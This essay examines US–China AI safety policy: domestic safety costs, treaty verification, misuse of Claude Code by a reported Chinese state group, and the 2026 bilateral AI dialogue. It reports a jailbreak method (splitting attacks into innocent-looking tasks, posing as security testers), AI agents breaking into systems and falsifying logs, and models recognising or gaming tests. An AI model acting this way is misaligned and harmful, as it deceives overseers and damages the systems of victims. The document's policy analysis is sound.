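The word "safety" is similarly ambiguous. Remler describes two tests by Chinese academics, ChineseSafe and ChiSafetyBench, that score models on whether they recognise text as safe or unsafe under Chinese regulations. DeepSeek's R1 did much better on them than OpenAI's GPT-4o. Chinese rules also require models to refuse to produce content that "subverts state power". A model can therefore do well on a Chinese safety test partly because it is good at spotting what a censor would remove. Remler goes further and says that China's rules for AI are an instrument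 of political control, "not about safety in the Western sense". That claim is about the rules' purpose, and a rule written for political control might still make a developer test its models more carefully.

Alignment still has some value between hostile states. Neither side gains if the other's military AI misreads an order and starts a fight that nobody wanted. But the methods that prevent this also make the AI a more dependable weapon.

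### Whether slowing down alone makes things worse

Some argue that safety at home not only leaves a large danger from AI abroad untouched but can increase it. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations made this argument in July 2026, when he interviewed Schneider for his podcast. He said a country should want to go "slow and safely everywhere or slow and safely nowhere". If the United States slows its developers and China does not, the threat from Chinese models keeps growing while American defences stand still.

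Suppose, using invented numbers, that the next American model can find ten serious software flaws a month that no current model can, and that Chinese models will match it eight months later. Defenders have time to fix 80 flaws before attackers get the same ability. If safety work delays the American model by three months and Chinese models still arrive on schedule, defenders have time to fix only 50.

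The example assumes that the Chinese schedule would not change. But Remler thinks distillation has helped Chinese developers keep up, and if they learn partly from American models, a delay in America should delay them too, though probably by less. The example also assumes that defenders have to wait as long as everyone else, but the American restrictions Mallaby had in mind mostly concerned who could use new models. A developer that keeps a model from the public but gives it to the people who maintain important software delays its own sales without delaying their repairs. Mallaby's argument is therefore much weaker against a staged release than against a pause in development.

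Schneider objected that a lead in model quality is useful because it gives Americans time to fix their systems. Mallaby answered that this was a coherent policy but a different one, the racing policy he associates with David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI. Sacks does not believe the United States can slow China's AI development, so he would not slow America's.

Mallaby draws a different conclusion. He doubts that better defences would be enough, above all against biological weapons, and wants Washington to talk to Beijing about open-weight models. People who think one-sided restraint makes no sense can therefore favour either racing or negotiating. Others who write about the balance of power reject negotiated limits altogether. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, stress how far AI could amplify a state's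 power, and think this is why the United States and China are investing so much in it.

### Useless, or only insufficient?

Neither Drexel and Kelley nor Remler shows that safety at home is useless, since American caution has some effect even if the risk from China is high. Drexel and Kelley say that the United States, as the leader in new capabilities, faces "a high risk of costly failures", and they urge American companies and the government to do more about safety.

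Safety measures at home also address some of the dangers raised by people who hold this view. If American models are as easy to copy as they fear, an American laboratory can make Chinese AI less dangerous by guarding its weights better. Remler's guidelines for companies that host Chinese models are also a safety measure at home, because they apply to AI run on American territory.

Safeguards at home can even hinder foreign governments' use of AI. Remler reports that in February 2026 OpenAI said it had banned an account linked to Chinese law enforcement, whose user had tried to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. OpenAI could do this because the user had chosen an American service. If the user had run a downloaded Chinese model instead, OpenAI would have seen nothing, though a social media company might still have caught the campaign's fake accounts.

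The case does show that safety at home is not enough, and the gap is very large for state use of AI. No American law applies to GoLaxy, and the company would benefit from any improvement in its tools.

The stronger claim, that safety work at home defeats itself, is true only if the work takes so long that the delay does more harm than the accidents prevented would have done. Mallaby and Sacks argue this, and their conclusion depends on what kind of safety work a country does and how long it takes. Drexel and Kelley do not argue it, and Remler thinks only that rules and research have focused too much on American developers.

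### Whether Chinese or American control would be worse

The argument from state use rests on a judgement that powerful AI would be worse in the hands of the Chinese state than the American one. People have argued about this at length on internet forums about AI risk. One participant suggested that China might be a better steward of global safety than the United States. Another replied by asking whether someone in China could post the opposite suggestion without fear of the consequences. The same critic asked where to find public debate in China about the state's collection of biometric data from Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority.

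Someone who has taught at a Chinese university replied that people in China speak more freely than Westerners think. By this person's account, the list of forbidden subjects is short: criticism of the party and of Xi Jinping, the Uyghurs, Tibet and Taiwan. It does not include the dangers of AI, the person said, and American universities have taboos too.

This answer is fair on accidents, since a Chinese scientist who can warn openly about losing control of AI may help to prevent it, but it is poor on state use. The subjects on the short list matter most there, because they include the people against whom the Chinese state has used AI, or might. Drexel and Kelley say that the use of AI in Xinjiang, where most Uyghurs live, "already amounts to a catastrophe". Remler adds that a Chinese company cannot appeal to an independent court when the government demands its data.

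Those who doubt that American control would be much better can point to what the United States has already done with AI, including its reported use of Claude to choose targets in Iran. They can also question how much courts and a free press restrain a government at war. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* suggests that the American story of a race with China may rest on misconceptions about China's aims for AI. If so, Americans may be comparing their own government with a partly inaccurate picture of China.

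The evidence favours the American system in one respect, which is that citizens, courts and journalists can challenge what the government does with AI and sometimes stop it. This protects Americans much more than foreigners. Chinese control is plainly a greater threat than American control to people in Taiwan, while people in Iran have good reason to think the opposite is true for them.

Another participant thought that before comparing what each country's leaders would do with an obedient superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), one should ask whether its developers could build one. This writer expected American developers to do better, because far more people in the United States were working on the problem, but had little confidence in either country. A government that cannot control its AI gets no advantage from having it first, however good its intentions.

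## The view that safety at home is worth having whatever others do

An AI system that escapes its developers' control in California can do damage there, however careful or careless developers in Beijing are. People who think safety at home is worth having whatever China does start from this point. They need to show that safety work takes fairly few resources, but they do not need to trust China or believe that its share of the risk is small.

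### Safety in parallel

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel". Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote it two months after the Trump–Xi summit in Beijing, which led to an agreement to start a government dialogue on AI. He thinks a binding agreement with real force is probably out of reach for now. He expects each country to keep building more powerful systems and to reduce the risks because it considers this essential to its own security, whatever the other does. He therefore thinks the decisions Washington and Beijing make at home matter most.

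In this scheme, contact between the two countries is meant to make AI systems in both safer, which would lower the chance of an accident that spreads across borders, and to show each government what the other does about safety. Sheehan expects that without this knowledge, leaders on each side will assume the other is ignoring safety to get ahead.

He does not ask either side to trust the other. If Chinese officials said they took some danger very seriously and were testing for it, the Americans could not just believe them. But he thinks a long conversation usually reveals whether people have thought seriously about a problem, which helps predict what they will do.

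But American officials might learn that their Chinese counterparts have done hardly any testing, and decide to speed up. Sheehan's argument depends on the truth usually being better than what each side imagines. He says that outsiders often wildly misunderstand how the other country regulates AI, but he does not show that they usually think it is worse than it is.

Self-interest is also a limited motive, because a government gains little from preventing harm abroad. Parallel safety should therefore work best against loss of control, and less well against weak safeguards on a model that would mainly harm people in other countries.

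Sheehan thinks one of the most valuable things to share would be ways of testing whether a new model can discover novel pathogens or deliberately evade a human operator's control. Learning to test for an ability can come close to learning to build it, so he offers a rule of thumb. If a technique would make a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. If exchanging techniques looks too risky, the two sides can discuss their general approach to testing instead.

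The numbers are illustrative, since nobody can measure safety as a single percentage. The rule is easy to accept for someone who mainly fears Chinese AI accidents, but someone who mainly fears state use of AI may see part of the 25% as a drawback.

Sheehan also expects the United States to learn from China. Research on frontier safety is more established in America, but China has spent four years making developers register and test their models, and he says this did not dramatically slow innovation. He would not copy the Chinese system, much of which he thinks conflicts with free speech and with American limits on state power.

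He thinks the United States should reject a Chinese offer to do more on safety in return for looser export controls on chips, because a government that treats safety as a half-hearted concession will not make real progress on a problem this hard. This fits the rest of his argument, since a country that makes its AI safer out of self-interest should not need anything in return. He concedes that the whole approach might not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

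### What safety rules cost

Sheehan does not estimate how much safety work would slow a country down. Scott Alexander, an American blogger who sides with the AI safety movement, tried to estimate this in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025). He looked at two state bills, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and a proposal for a federal law. All three contained similar requirements for the largest developers. These companies would have to publish a safety policy, not retaliate against whistleblowers, test whether their models could hack critical infrastructure or help create biological weapons, and tell the government if a model could do either.

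Alexander estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test frontier models, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year respectively. He assumed similar work would cost a company $25 million and expected training GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion, so testing would add about 0.1% to the cost of training. People at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested 1% instead. He added perhaps another 1% for the rules he expected campaigners to ask for next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

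He compared this with America's advantage in compute, the processing power available for AI. He estimated that the United States has about ten times as much compute as China, which gives it a lead of one to two years. If training becomes 2% more expensive, the United States can train a model 9.8 times as big as China's best, instead of 10 times.

If each doubling of the compute advantage adds the same amount of time to the lead, a 2% loss shortens the lead by a little under 1%, or three to six days. In case he is badly wrong, Alexander also considers ten rules that each add 10% to the cost of training. Together they would double that cost and use up about 30% of the lead. That would be four to seven months on his estimate of the lead, or two to three months if the lead is six to nine months, as more recent estimates suggest.

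Alexander thinks chips matter far more than safety rules. He cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of the compute each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. Smuggling at the usual rate would reduce that to 10 times, and openly selling China advanced chips, as has been proposed, would reduce it to about 1.7 times. The drop from 31 to 1.7 is eighteenfold, while the safety rules would cost 2%. Alexander therefore finds it odd that some people, including David Sacks, oppose safety rules for the sake of the race but support selling chips to China.

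He thinks some safety measures might lengthen the lead. SB 53 makes large developers report how they protect unreleased weights, and good protection against a hostile AI escaping also helps stop Chinese spies from stealing the weights. Chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. He is more worried about laws against AI bias, such as Colorado's 2024 law, because they burden every school, hospital and small business that uses AI to make decisions. He expects China to compete mainly in putting AI to use, which such laws would slow in America.

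Rohit Krishnan, another blogger, replied in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. He mostly agrees with Alexander's individual points but rejects the conclusion. His main objection is that nobody can separate safety work from the rest of a company's work. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but Krishnan thinks it slows the business by much more than that. He accepts that the lawyers presumably prevent enough trouble to be worth it.

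He also argues that rules tend to expand, as they did in finance after 2008 and in aviation after the 11 September 2001 attacks. He doubts that China will be content to stay well behind. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, has said he believes in superintelligence, and the Communist Party can move money quickly when it sees a strategic opportunity.

Krishnan is right that a share of training costs is a poor measure of delay. A test that costs almost no money can still hold up a release for two weeks, which is already more than three to six days. But Alexander had multiplied the direct cost by ten to allow for this kind of friction, and Krishnan offers no better figure. The Facebook example gives the lawyers' share of the staff without measuring how much they slow the company. Sheehan's remark about Chinese regulation is more relevant, but he doesn't measure the effect either. Even if rules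 added 10% to training costs, five times Alexander's total, they would use up only about 4% of the lead.

A weaker version of the point about growing rules still holds. Governments wrote the finance and aviation rules after disasters, and Alexander uses the reaction to 11 September to argue that light rules now could prevent much heavier ones later. But his estimate covers only the rules people were proposing in 2025 and the ones he expected next, not a rule that would make developers wait a year. He also admits that rules strong enough to slow America substantially may come.

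His argument about spies has held up less well. Krishnan answered that companies already guard their weights, and that theft did not seem to be driving Chinese progress. More recent complaints are about distillation. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused Chinese AI firms of trying to extract and copy Claude's abilities. Better security for the weights would not stop that, but checking customers' identities might.

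The comparison with chips holds up best, because Krishnan also thinks chip embargoes are probably good. Anyone worried enough about the lead to oppose a 2% cost should be much more worried about chip sales.

Neither writer shows that the rules would make AI much safer, and if the rules did nothing, even 2% would be too much. Krishnan asks what several of the proposals would achieve and how anyone would measure it. He still sees some value in whistleblower protection and testing models before release. He wants people to debate particular rules rather than take sides on safety regulation in general.

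### Foreign attackers who use domestic models

Safety at home also lets developers cut off foreigners who misuse their models, as OpenAI did with the user who planned a campaign against Japan's prime minister. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes another such case, the Claude Code attacks of September 2025. Anthropic attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002, and confirmed a handful of break-ins among about 30 targets.

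The hackers built a system around Claude Code that divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or checking a password. Each job looked legitimate on its own. They also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing their clients' defences. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and exploring the victim's internal systems, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

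Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to break in, whether to use stolen passwords and which data to take. Claude sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work or presented public information as an important discovery, so the hackers had to check what it told them.

Claude's training to refuse harmful work did not stop the campaign from starting, and Anthropic detected it only because it went on for so long. The company investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them, warning victims and working with the authorities. Afterwards it improved its classifiers, the automated filters that scan for signs of misuse.

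Many security specialists were unconvinced by Anthropic's announcement. Heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the traces that help other defenders recognise an attacker. Daniel Card called the announcement "a marketing stunt". Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, did not believe the attackers could get models to do what nobody else could. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) reports a wider complaint in the industry that it was unclear what the AI had done. China's foreign ministry said Anthropic had made its accusation without evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*.

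Part of Anthropic's evidence that Claude worked independently is the operation's speed, which peaked at several requests a second. No person could type that fast, but ordinary hacking software is also very fast, and the group relied heavily on it, so the 80 to 90% figure deserves some caution. The argument for domestic safety does not depend on that figure, though. Even if Claude did only half as much, the hackers were still using an American service, and its owner found and banned them.

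The attribution to the Chinese state is harder to judge, since Anthropic did not publish the evidence that outsiders would need to check it. Charles Li of TeamT5 has said that Chinese hackers want Western models, which would explain why some state hackers use a service even though its owner can watch them.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes indicators of compromise for several newer cases, which partly answers the earlier criticism. Anthropic found that every class of attacker it investigated had adopted GTG-1002's way of working. One group, GTG-10007, was made up of Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha, two of them undergraduates. They targeted about fifty organisations around the world and had Claude search for unknown flaws in security products, even while they were away.

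GTG-10007 scouted foreign governments' networks, but Anthropic says all the group's hands-on break-ins targeted victims in China. Banning the group therefore protected Chinese organisations too, so Beijing has a practical reason to care how carefully American developers run their services, whatever it thinks of Anthropic's accusations.

Banning accounts works less well when attackers use stolen ones. A French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. Attackers can also switch to a less strict supplier, as the Zhuhai hacker did after briefly trying Claude Code.

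Safeguards therefore achieve more when they cover models that attackers cannot replace. Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have additional safeguards, although it can report only the misuse it detects. If Anthropic is right, attackers must use weaker models until a developer with laxer safeguards catches up.

### Sharing safety methods with a rival

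A country that fears accidents abroad may want to make its rival's AI safer as well as its own. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case from the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both sides wanted to avoid accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

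Sharing did not go as well elsewhere. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), American officials feared that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, raising the overall risk. A lack of earlier contact also hindered sharing with both Pakistan and China. RAND therefore sees a case for American AI specialists getting to know their Chinese counterparts now, even if they achieve little at first.

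Such relationships need to be maintained. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) traces American and Chinese work on nuclear science and safety back to the political opening of the early 1970s. In 2016 the two countries opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing. But NTI, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, said in July 2026 that rivalry had derailed official cooperation on nuclear security. Outside experts were still meeting at the centre.

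AI safety methods are harder to share than locks for bombs, which don't make the bombs more powerful. Many techniques that make a model safer also make it more capable. RAND's examples include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. The same method can teach a model to respect freedom and equality or to follow Communist Party ideology. A developer could use a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack. Even mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a model works inside and could help show that it is safe, has occasionally inspired more efficient designs. Efficient designs are especially useful to Chinese developers, who have fewer advanced chips.

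RAND also applies the worry about Pakistan to AI, and compares it to giving a driver seatbelts and brakes. China might trust a more reliable system with military work that it would not give to an erratic one. If the system were only slightly safer, it could still fail and start a crisis.

One objection is that Chinese researchers will discover most of these methods anyway. RAND partly accepts this but thinks a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress becomes much faster. That is a reason to keep new methods secret, but it hardly applies to published ones. American and Chinese researchers also already work together. Bucknall and colleagues found that China has been the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

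Bucknall and colleagues tried to work out which areas of safety research carry the least risk. They considered whether sharing would advance AI everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage. They examined four areas:

| Area | Example | A danger of sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much compute a developer used | A hidden backdoor could let a country fake compliance |
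| Protocols | Agreeing what counts as an AI incident | Countries may push for standards that favour themselves |
| Infrastructure | Building a shared computing cluster | A partner could misuse the cluster or tamper with it |
| Evaluations | Testing models for dangerous abilities | Methods for bringing out an ability can also improve it |

They judge verification and protocols less challenging than infrastructure and evaluations, but don't rule out any of the four. Verification often only has to confirm a claim that one side has already made, so the two sides can limit what it reveals. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let countries fly over one another's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Evaluators often want to find out the most a model can do, so telling it to "think step by step" is useful in a test. Developers later built that instruction into some of their products.

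This is a problem for Sheehan, because the tests he most wants to share are in one of the riskier areas. But the study compares only risks, and the safest things to share may also be the least useful. Protocols are low-risk largely because they record what both sides already know, so neither side learns much from them. RAND still prefers such non-technical subjects, and thinks the United States could learn from China about reporting AI incidents, which all three of China's AI regulations required as of early 2025.

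Sheehan's own rule could help decide which evaluations to share. A test of whether a model tries to escape its operator's control would probably help a rival's army less than a test of whether it can design pathogens, and it addresses a danger both countries face. Sharing the escape test first would be a reasonable compromise.

Verification would help with Sheehan's other aim, which is to let each country see what the other does. For now his approach has to rely mostly on conversation, because the methods for checking how much compute a country uses are at an early stage. If these methods improve, governments could also use them to enforce a binding limit, though safety in parallel does not require one.

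## The view that only joint limits protect, and what has been agreed

In the earlier example, where either of two countries could cause an AI catastrophe, the home country's safety work lowered the total risk from 19% to 11.8%. When the rival did the same work, the total fell to about 4%. People who favour joint limits want that second reduction. They doubt that a country can get it by setting a good example, because each government has a reason to leave safety work to others. If governments agree to binding joint limits, each can make its developers wait without fearing that another is using the time to get ahead.

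An agreement would also ease Amodei's worry about using up the American lead, because the lead would not shrink if both sides slowed equally.

The argument for joint limits is strongest for loss of control, since one uncontrolled system in any country may be enough to endanger people everywhere. On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay called "Superintelligence is Arriving". *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, a report by the US government's international broadcaster, Voice of America, quotes him as finding it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are in every field. Wang appealed to AI researchers to leave the "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Such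 a law would bind developers in the United States, but if Wang is right about control, it would protect Americans only until somebody abroad built a superintelligent system.

Joint limits could also cover how governments use AI, which safety work in one country hardly affects. Two governments can agree not to use AI in a particular way, but each then has to check whether the other is complying.

### What a treaty would limit

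*A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, goes much further than anything Washington or Beijing has proposed. It begins with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models, to give people time to work out how to build safe ones. During that time, four rules would apply:

- Nobody may build AI that improves other AI.
- Nobody may build a system that can escape the environment it runs in.
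- Models must be predictable and stay within known bounds.
- Any model above a certain size needs a licence.

Each country would have a regulator with "adequate independence from political decision-making". The regulator could stop a training run, revoke a licence, prosecute individuals, or dissolve a company and auction its assets. Cloud companies would have to know who their customers are and be able to cut off those customers' access to computing. An international treaty would link the national systems.

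A breach of the licensing rule would be the easiest to notice, because the plan measures a model's size mainly by the computing power used to train it, and computing power needs physical machines. The ban on AI that improves other AI would be much harder to police, because programmers at AI companies already use models to write code, and the same agent could repair a website or speed up a training run. Enforcing the rule on escape would require testing each model, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

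### What inspectors could check

Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, which need large buildings, cooling equipment and a lot of electricity. Satellite images can show the buildings, and power companies know how much electricity they use, but neither the images nor the power records show whether a data centre is answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model.

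In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check AI developers' training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights it was working on. The developer would record every training run in enough detail for inspectors to repeat parts of it. Inspectors would choose chips at random and check that their snapshots matched the declared runs. They would also have to track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could build up a hidden stock.

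Random checks can work even if inspectors see only a few of the chips. Suppose a forbidden run uses 1% of a country's registered chips. Inspectors who examine 300 registered chips at random have a 95% chance of picking at least one used in the run. If the run uses 0.1% of the chips, the chance falls to 26%, but inspecting 300 chips every month would raise it to 97% if the run lasted a year. Checks of registered chips cannot detect a run that uses only unregistered ones.

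| Check | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registers | How many advanced chips each company has | Smuggled chips and undeclared production |
| Satellite images and power use | Where the large data centres are and how busy they are | What the chips are computing |
| Snapshots saved by the chips | Whether a declared training run is the real one | Chips whose built-in software someone has altered |
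| Model tests | Dangerous abilities in the models handed over | Abilities a model conceals, and models kept secret |
| Inspectors on site | Whether the machines and records match the declaration | Sites that nobody has declared |

Because Chinese companies rent chips in Malaysia, Singapore and Norway, a treaty between Washington and Beijing would need those countries' help too.

Even a perfect count of the computing used in training would leave ways around a limit. A developer could train several models just below the limit and merge them into a more capable one. It could also let a finished model compute for longer on each question, which improves the answers without more training. Training also keeps getting more efficient. DeepSeek's V3 came close to the performance of much larger Western models with far less computing. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, after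 ten years a developer could reach it with about a thousandth of the original amount. The limit in a 20-year moratorium would have to keep falling, and it would eventually cover machines that ordinary companies own. Inspections therefore look most promising for an agreement that lasts a few years and covers only the largest training runs.

### Whether Chinese regulators could enforce one

A critic who compared *A Narrow Path* with how China is governed thinks the plan would fail there as written. The plan requires independent national regulators, but a Chinese regulator answers to the party and comes under pressure from ministries, local governments and favoured companies. In the critic's scenario, the regulator first overlooks a little under-reporting on a training run, then a test on which a model has deliberately done badly, and eventually has no idea what the laboratory is building.

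Local officials could make this worse because Beijing rewards them for growth, investment and prestige, and a successful AI company brings all three. During the clean-air campaign that China began in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and switched off monitors to protect their factories. They changed only when Beijing bypassed them and sent its own inspectors. Companies evade rules too. The shopping company Pinduoduo released apps that exploited flaws in Android phones to collect users' data and interfere with rival apps, and few people inside the company had the independence or skill to object.

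The critic offers civil nuclear power as a counter-example. The UN's International Atomic Energy Agency inspects sites in China together with the China Atomic Energy Authority and the National Nuclear Safety Administration. Both Chinese bodies sit within ministries led by the Communist Party, so neither is independent in the way *A Narrow Path* requires. By most accounts the arrangement still works well, because the inspectors are competent and outsiders can check their findings. The critic would therefore drop the demand for independence and ask for work that foreigners can verify.

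China's nuclear inspections are good evidence against the claim that no Chinese regulator could ever enforce a treaty, but they are a limited precedent for AI. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, China chooses which of its civil sites to offer for inspection, and its weapons programme stays closed. Inspectors can visit a power station without seeing a warhead factory, but the same DeepSeek model can serve a shop and an army unit, so an inspector who examined it thoroughly would learn something about both.

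The clean-air campaign also suggests that enforcement in China depends heavily on what the central government wants. The critic expects Beijing to have less reason to comply with a treaty as Chinese companies learn to make their own advanced chips, since it would have less to lose from being cut off. That may take a while. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that China is "probably many years behind" in chips. The United States might also change its mind, and the critic thinks it and its leading laboratories may currently be a bigger obstacle to a treaty than China.

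### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, but announced no agreement. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons (*O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report on volny.centrum.cz). They did not set up a way to check compliance, and doing so would be hard because neither country would let the other inspect its nuclear command.

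Presidents Trump and Xi discussed guardrails for AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). The resulting dialogue began in September, within the two countries' trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry announced this first round on 24 September, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report from UDN, names Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng as the team leaders. Holding the AI dialogue within the trade talks gives it senior negotiators and a regular timetable, but may also tempt either side to bargain safety against tariffs and chips. Sheehan, who prefers parallel safety work, warned the United States against such a bargain.

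*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that Trump was still rejecting guardrails in public when the first round took place. At the Washington summit later that week, he and Xi agreed to set up a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House also announced an agreement to say "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI. China's foreign ministry kept the term AI. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the ministry's description of a "China-US AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. Apart from the name, the two governments described the outcome in similar terms.

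In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control. He also warned against illusions about how far the two countries differed. Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected.

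Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Trump told reporters that safety measures "at least on a minimal basis" would be a good thing. When they asked what that meant, he replied that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech site iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

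The next day, back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report from American public radio, calls this a new move for him but adds that nobody had explained what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. At APEC he had said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. That position is compatible with voluntary guardrails but hard to reconcile with any that include inspectors.

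Bessent was more specific on television that day, saying the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions". He added that AI should never authorise a major military operation by itself. VOA notes that none of the written statements from the meeting included this, and volny.centrum.cz notes that the Chinese account names no limits on military systems. It is also unclear whether a commander would have to approve each strike or could approve a whole operation at once. At the reported pace of the American strikes in Iran, more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, one officer approving every strike would have had less than a minute and a half for each. Both governments could therefore sincerely claim to keep people involved while machines made most of the decisions.

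The talks that were meant to fill in such details came after the leaders' meeting. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article of 24 November whose title asks what the dialogue should discuss next, still described the round as due that month. UDN gave the date as 27 November. When the leaders parted in Shenzhen, the position was as follows:

| Subject | Who has stated it | What was still open |
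|---|---|---|
| People decide on the use of nuclear weapons | Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Any means of checking |
| A channel for AI incidents | Both governments, September 2026 | What counts as an incident, who staffs the channel, what follows an alert |
| A regular AI dialogue | Both governments, September 2026 | The agenda beyond "risks and benefits" |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent, as an expectation | Which methods, and who would share them |
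| People involved in military decisions | Bessent; China says only that AI must stay under human control | Which decisions, how much involvement, any means of checking |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump; Xi called for coordination | Everything |

None of this limits what either country may build. The nearest thing to a limit on American developers is a domestic accord, in which China has no part. Several of the largest companies signed it with the Trump administration in September, to control their models, and on 3 December they agreed on deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by the end of 2026 each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor safety, and to announce how it will make sure its models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways.

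### What would trigger a warning

Bessent has said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other about a serious incident involving its own models. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that no public statement defined the threshold for such a warning.

Specialists VOA interviewed before the meeting had different ideas about where the threshold should be. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent getting into websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

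These thresholds would give different results for the incidents of 2026. Nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. That break-in would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. An OpenAI agent also breached an Australian government health data portal. Triolo's test, read literally, would not cover this breach, because Australia is neither of the two countries, and whether it met Chan's would depend on how much harm the agent did. The Chinese agent that mined cryptocurrency on Alibaba's cloud would probably have met neither test, though foreign safety researchers would like to hear about early failures of this kind.

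Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government has some reason to report an accident, to show the other side that no attack is under way, but this gives it no reason to report an attack by its own hackers. The channel is therefore much better suited to loss of control than to state use. Private misuse falls in between, because Beijing might be willing to warn Washington about a criminal it had caught but might also be embarrassed by him.

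Neither government can warn the other about an incident it doesn't know about. Triolo says both countries would first need rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents at home, and technical staff to handle the reports. China already had some such rules. The dates in the American accord concern boards, auditors and internal controls, not reporting incidents to the government. Even companies that are legally required to report incidents can report only what they notice, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified logs to try to hide what they were doing.

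### Whether a weak agreement would be worse than none

A country that keeps a treaty while its rival secretly breaks it may end up worse off than if it had signed nothing. How much worse depends on whether the first country to build very powerful AI decides the outcome for everyone.

If either country can cause the catastrophe, cheating does little extra damage. In the example at the start of this section, a rival that signs the treaty and then ignores it brings the total risk back up to 11.8%, the level the home country could achieve by acting alone. The home country loses only the improvement it had hoped for, unless it has also neglected its defences because it trusted the treaty.

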